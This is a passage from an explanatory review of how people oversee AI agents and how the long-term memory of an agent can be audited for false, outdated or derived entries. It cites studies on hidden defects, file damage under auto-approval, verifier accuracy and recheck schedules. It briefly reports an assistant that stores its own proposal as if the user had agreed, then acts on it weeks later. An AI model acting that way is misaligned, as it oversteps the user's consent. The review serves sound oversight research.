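An obvious failure can restore attention, but perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed. They fixed 12 of the 24 that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group is very small, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

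Many users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, such as the name of a script but not what it would do. Better presentation helps only somewhat. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

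Users do seem to examine some requests closely. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and 3% of permission prompts. The difference may arise because plans need changes more often, but reviewing a plan is also a better use of limited attention than reviewing another routine command, because rolling back changes does not fix a faulty plan.

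## Auditing the memory of an agent that runs for months

A false belief normally disappears when the run ends, unless the agent has written it into persistent memory. This memory is text that the harness keeps between sessions, putting parts of it back into the model's context when they seem relevant. It may include facts about a user or project, past decisions, conversation summaries, and rules the agent has drawn from its own experience. Months can pass before a task depends on a particular entry, so a false entry can stay latent far longer than an error within one run.

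### How a false entry arises and spreads

Some entries are wrong from the start. Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected examples in *TRUSTMEM* from agents that condense text into memory. According to one source, none of a church's mosaics had survived, but the agent stored a description of them covering the walls and dome. Another agent read a list of sample commands and recorded that its user had checked Shell's share price. Such errors were much rarer than omissions. In the best existing system for each type of error, about 13% of updates left out something important, 0.7% distorted a fact and 0.02% invented one.

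An agent can also store its own proposal as if the user had agreed to it. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an assistant that offers to decline future sales pitches. The user moves on without answering, and weeks later the assistant declines one. The team tested four models with several memory systems on matched pairs of conversations, one in which the user accepted the proposal and one in which the user ignored it. The agent was supposed to act in the first case and ask in the second. No combination of model and memory system got both right in more than 23% of pairs. Agents that could see the full conversation got both right in at most 14%, so memory is only part of the problem.

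Other entries are true when stored but later become outdated. *Many Steps into One* (2026) examined 1,456 episodes in which this had happened to a stored answer, and in 86% of them the memory had been perfect before the change. A long record of success is therefore a poor reason to trust an entry today. Memory systems also miss changes that the user tells them about. Yang and colleagues found that the commercial systems Zep, Mem0 and Supermemory failed to record 52%, 74% and 82% of updates, respectively, on the HaluMem test.

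A false entry does no harm until the agent retrieves it, but then the effect can be large. In *ERRAND*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) gave an agent 26 stored facts about a simulated world, such as which paths were open, and then changed some of them without notice. The agent succeeded in 85.8% of the steps that relied on an unchanged fact and 6.3% of those that relied on a changed one. Outdated memory can be worse than none. In a navigation task in *When Memory Lies* (2026), GPT-4o reached its goal 14.4% of the time with outdated memory and 28.8% of the time with none.

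False entries can also produce new false entries, which *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls error reproduction. A false rule shapes what the agent does, and when the agent later draws lessons from the record of those actions, it writes a new rule that repeats the mistake. Deleting the original rule leaves the rules derived from it in place. The evidence so far is an association between earlier and later rules, which does not prove causation.

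Their remedy is to store only the records of past runs, write new guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. This gave the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and task set. The system also learned how best to use the records for each task, so discarding the guidance may not explain the whole gain.

### Why a checksum cannot find it

A checksum can detect that an agent's notes have been corrupted but not that they are false, just as check bits match a result that the processor calculated wrongly. When a fact changes, the note about it becomes outdated but the file stays the same, so the checksum still matches.

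To find a false entry, an audit has to compare it with something outside the memory. The original conversation can show whether the agent recorded the entry correctly. To find out whether the entry is still true, the audit has to check the current facts, for example by opening the file, querying the price or asking the user.

### An eight-month record from one project

*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) is a detailed record of an agent's memory in daily use. Helwig, an independent researcher, has worked with Claude Code since January 2026 on a simulation program that now has 633,000 lines. The memory contains 389 curated files and a searchable index of about 19,000 passages. Detailed logging began on 2 July, so the figures cover only the last two of the eight months.

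Small programs called hooks fill and search this memory. The harness runs them at set moments, such as when a session starts or a prompt arrives, and each hook writes a log entry before it does its work. By 30 August the log listed 78,933 hook runs, of which 85 had failed.

| Cause | Failures | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Windows text encoding | 20 | 2 July |
| Faults and lock conflicts in the search database | 34 | 2–6 July |
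| Interrupted or duplicate processing of new material | 17 | 7–20 July |
| Control characters in stored text | 14 | 8 July–10 August |

All but one of the failures occurred in the first three weeks. Helwig attributes the improvement mainly to repairs, but attributes the end of four of the failures to luck because they stopped without an identifiable fix.

Eleven automatic checks run at the start of each session. The log shows 90 session boundaries in 60 days, so the checks ran about every 16 hours on average. Among other things, they test whether new documents have reached the index, every expected hook has run, the files are intact and the search model responds. They also raise an alarm if the summary the agent sees at the start of a session has stopped changing.

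Helwig deliberately kept language models out of these eleven checks, which only compare values such as file ages and counts with fixed limits. They test whether the memory system is working, not whether its contents are true, so a store full of false entries would pass all of them if the entries were recent and intact.

Before a decision or failed approach enters the project's permanent record, the agent usually reviews it and a person looks over the results in batches. Only 106 of 340 candidates passed. A standing rule also tells the agent to verify claims from old documents before acting on them. Neither measure is a periodic audit, so an entry that becomes false after approval can remain until somebody tries to use it.

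The record covers one project with no comparison period, and its author built the system. The agent that uses the memory also helped run it and write the paper. Helwig did not measure the resources that maintenance required. The claim that no failure was silent applies only to the kinds of failure the system was designed to record, which do not include a hook that crashes before writing its log entry.

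The recent period without failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. All 2,121 hook runs succeeded in the ten days that Helwig examined most closely, but by the 3/N rule of thumb, the failure rate could still have been as high as 0.14%, which is above the two-month average of 0.11%. Helwig has published a plan to switch the checks off for 14 days and measure how much longer faults go unnoticed, which would be better evidence.

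### Checking entries against the history

*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) introduces DerivAudit, an audit that tests whether the earlier conversation supports a memory entry. It splits each entry into claims and checks that the conversation supports all of them. If an entry says that a user moved to Boston because of a new job, the conversation must support the move, the job and the connection between them.

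They applied it to 400 unedited entries from two public collections of long conversations. The cited passages did not sufficiently support 42.5% of the entries in one collection and 51.0% in the other. When the audit also searched the rest of the earlier conversation, it found support for about 60% of these entries, so most of them were valid but had incomplete citations. About a fifth of all entries still lacked support. One of them recorded a woman's hope of founding a sports academy as a project already under way.

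Language models assigned most of the labels, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with 96% of the labels in it. Of the 391 entries with a settled label, 313 had support and 78 did not. Liu and Zhao then tested whether three open-weight models could tell the two groups apart before the agent saved the entries. The table gives the results for the most thorough method, which used the wider history and checked each claim. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

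| Verifier | Unsupported entries rejected (of 78) | Valid entries rejected (of 313) | Unsupported share of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 18 | 29 | 17.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 32 | 19 | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9 | 8 | 18.4% |

Even the best verifier accepted 59% of the unsupported entries, and Qwen rejected more valid entries than unsupported ones. Larger models might do better, but the study did not test any.

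Stricter checking can make verifiers reject more valid entries. When Liu and Zhao asked the verifiers to confirm four additional true details about valid entries, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed. Each extra question gives a verifier another chance to reject a good entry, just as repeated checks on an agent's steps reject more correct work.

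Losing a valid entry can be as harmful as keeping a distorted one. On questions that required a particular memory, removing it raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 percentage points, and replacing it with a distorted version raised the rate by 84 to 93 points.

False rejections matter even more if the audit runs repeatedly. Gemma wrongly rejected about 6% of valid entries. If its mistakes were independent from one audit to the next and it deleted whatever it rejected, only 53% of the valid entries would be left after ten audits. A periodic audit should therefore set doubtful entries aside for a closer look instead of deleting them.

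This kind of audit also cannot find facts that have changed since the conversation. If a user gave an address and later moved without mentioning it, the history still supports the old address.

### Entries that depend on other entries

When a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the old address is out of date, and so are the restaurant tips and commuting plans that depend on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, propose a method for finding such entries. It stores links between entries and works as follows:

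1. When new information arrives, a language model compares it with the stored entries and marks any that it replaces as superseded.
2. The system follows the links from each superseded entry. It marks conclusions that relied on the entry as needing verification, and keeps decisions based on those conclusions only as history.
3. When a question arrives, the system gives preference to current entries, unless the question is about the past.
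4. Another model call checks whether the question assumes something that is no longer true.

The method never deletes the old text, because it may still be the right answer to a question about the past.

The test had 100 cases, each with six stored entries and three questions. PACMI got 3 of the 300 answers wrong, compared with 29 for the best of five other methods. The whole difference came from questions that relied on an outdated assumption, such as a request for local tips in Sydney after the move.

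Most of that gain came from the final check of the question. Without it, the system gave wrong answers to 50 of the 100 questions that contained an outdated assumption. Without tracing dependent entries, it made 11 errors in all instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Tracing had little opportunity to help because the memory was small and the model could usually see most of it anyway. The researchers also supplied the links by hand, whereas a real system would have to infer them. PACMI made 400 extra model calls in the test, while the other methods made at most 100.

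Few memory systems record such links. *Always-On Agents* found some form of auditing in 88 of the works it covers, and notes that without a record of where entries came from, an audit can inspect only their current content. Such an audit cannot find the entries that were derived from a false rule.

Those descendants could outpace the audit. Suppose that each false entry leads to r new ones between two audits, and that each audit removes a share p of the false entries. From one audit to the next, their number changes by a factor of (1 + r)(1 − p), so it falls only if

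r < p/(1 − p).

r has to stay below 0.69 with Gemma's detection rate of 41%, and below 0.30 with Qwen's 23%. More frequent audits reduce r because they leave less time for copying, but they do not help if every audit misses the same entries. Nobody has measured r in a working agent.

### When the audit rewrites the memory

An audit that only checks entries does not change their wording. Many memory systems, however, have a model merge and reword their entries after every task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) found that this rewriting can destroy useful information.

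In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and had it turn them into lessons. GPT-5.4 had already solved all 19 without any memory. When it rewrote its memory after each puzzle, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 54%. When it drew lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

Some decline was likely because the test used only puzzles that the model had already solved, and it may have solved some of them by luck. But both conditions used the same puzzles, and accuracy fell in only one. In a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten.

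The pattern also appeared when a coding agent had full control of its memory and could inspect, revise or delete any entry.

| Model | Without memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best result in a series is partly luck, so measuring from it exaggerates the later fall. Even so, accuracy fell by at least 10 points with all four models, and GPT-5.5 ended up worse than it had been without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 still benefited from its memory at the end.

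A further experiment separated the effects of rewriting and deleting. With GPT-5.4 and ordinary rewriting, accuracy after 400 steps was 43.2%. It was 50.0% when the model could only add entries, and 64.0% when it could add and delete them but not edit them. Keeping the raw records without drawing lessons from them gave 76.6%. An audit that removes bad entries can therefore help, but one that rewords everything resembles a valve test that introduces new faults. Rewording more often does more damage, and later audits cannot restore lost details unless the agent has kept the original records.

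Liu and Zhao saw similar damage in entries condensed over repeated rounds. With Gemma, the share of entries that gave the wrong time for an event rose from 8.4% to 69.7% by the fourth round. The share that confused plans or possibilities with actual events rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. The entries differed between rounds, so condensing may not fully explain the increases.

Overwriting can help when a single value is outdated. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested agents on tasks in which a fact changed between sessions. Agents whose memory overwrote the old value succeeded in 70–100% of tasks, depending on the type of work. Agents whose memory kept both values and searched for the relevant one succeeded in 35–70%. Each test had only five sessions, too few to show damage from hundreds of rewrites. Correct entries also did not guarantee correct actions, since the agent with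 the search-based memory was shown the latest value in 55 tasks and used it in only 30.

However, overwriting an entry erases its earlier value. In the PACMI test, a method that rewrote entries in place answered only 42% of historical questions correctly. On this evidence, the safest policy is to replace a value only when new information contradicts it, keep the old version with a date, and leave unrelated entries alone.

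### How often to recheck an entry

The square-root rule can give an audit interval for a stored fact, but several of the inputs are guesses.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one recheck | 361 tokens | Simulation by Wu and colleagues |
| Fall in success when the entry is false | 79.5 percentage points | The same simulation |
| Cost of a failed task | 20,000 tokens | Assumption |
| Average time until an entry becomes false | 200 days | Assumption, which nobody has measured for a working agent's memory |
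| Use of an entry | Once every 10 days | Assumption, also unmeasured |

Each use of a false entry then costs 0.795 × 20,000 = 15,900 tokens on average. With one use every ten days, a false entry costs h = 1,590 tokens a day. The fault rate is λ = 1/200 = 0.005 a day, so the best interval is

T* = √(2 × 361/(0.005 × 1,590)) ≈ 9.5 days.

Each audit of a memory of 389 entries, the size of Helwig's curated collection, would take about 140,000 tokens. The rechecks and the remaining harm would together come to about 29,500 tokens a day.

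The result depends heavily on the unmeasured inputs. If entries became false after 20 days on average, the best interval would be 3 days, and if they stayed true for 2,000 days on average, it would be 30. If the frequency of use were also wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the interval could be anywhere from one day to three months. The calculation assumes that a recheck finds every false entry. If it found only 41% of them, as Gemma did in the DerivAudit test, the best interval would be about half as long.

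Checking a fact just before relying on it may be better than following a fixed schedule. An agent can often do this, whereas nobody can test a shutdown valve at the moment of an emergency. In this example, checking before every use prevents all the harm and comes to a total of 36 tokens a day per entry, compared with 76 for the best fixed schedule. Checking before use has the lower total for any entry that the agent uses less than about once every 2.3 days.

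The entry also doesn't need another check if it was checked recently. If the last check was *a* days ago, the chance that the entry has become false is about 0.005*a*, so using it unchecked wastes about 80*a* tokens on average. A recheck takes 361 tokens, so it saves tokens on average in that task if the last check was more than about 4.5 days ago.

Periodic audits still make sense for entries the agent uses constantly, such as project instructions it reads at the start of every session. Helwig's project has 1.5 sessions a day. If one task per session depends on the entry, the best interval between audits is about 2.5 days, and auditing on that schedule costs roughly half as much as checking the entry before every use.

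Wu and colleagues built a scheduler on similar reasoning. Let q be the probability that an entry is no longer true. If the entry is in use, a recheck could prevent a loss ℓ, and if the system has set it aside, a recheck could recover a benefit g. The value of a recheck is

min{qℓ, (1 − q)g},

which is zero when the agent is certain either way. Between checks, q moves gradually towards its long-run average. The scheduler also multiplies this value by how often the agent uses the entry, and pays for a recheck only if the result justifies the steps it takes. If the agent happens to observe the fact during other work, it updates q for free.

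In a 2,000-step test that allowed up to 12 recheck steps per hundred, the agent succeeded in 51.1% of relevant steps without rechecks, 61.4% with rechecks at fixed intervals and 71.9% with the scheduler. Without a limit, the scheduler still used only 11% of steps for rechecks. Another policy, which set its intervals from published estimates of how long facts last, achieved 68.3% when those estimates were right but only 46.7% when the facts changed at other rates. The agent was a small model in a scripted world, where each recheck gave a clear answer.

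*Springdrift* (2026), a system for long-running agents, discounts stored facts by age instead of rechecking them. By default, its confidence in a fact halves every 30 days. This gradually reduces the influence of old entries but does not detect errors. A fact that became false yesterday keeps nearly all the weight it had, while one that is still true after four months has only a sixteenth of its original weight.

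### Scheduled clean-up at OpenAI

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a similar problem at OpenAI, where the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote an entire software product of about a million lines over five months. Codex copied patterns from the existing code, including bad ones, so mistakes spread. The engineers at first spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up the code, but could not keep pace.

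The team then wrote rules for the code and scheduled background tasks in which Codex looks for violations and proposes corrections, most of which people can review in under a minute. Another recurring task searches the documentation for passages that no longer match the code. The team had also tried putting all its guidance for the agent in one large file, but the file quickly filled with outdated rules. They replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that points to separate documents, which automatic checks can examine more easily.

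According to Lopopolo, the team now catches bad patterns daily, before they can spread for days or weeks. If each clean-up found every bad pattern, moving from a weekly to a daily schedule would cut a pattern's average life from 3.5 days to half a day, leaving Codex less time to copy it. The clean-up tasks rewrite the code, but each correction is a separate change the team can review and reverse. Lopopolo does not give the number of bad patterns before and after the move to daily clean-ups, and the team does not yet know how well such a codebase will stay coherent over several years.
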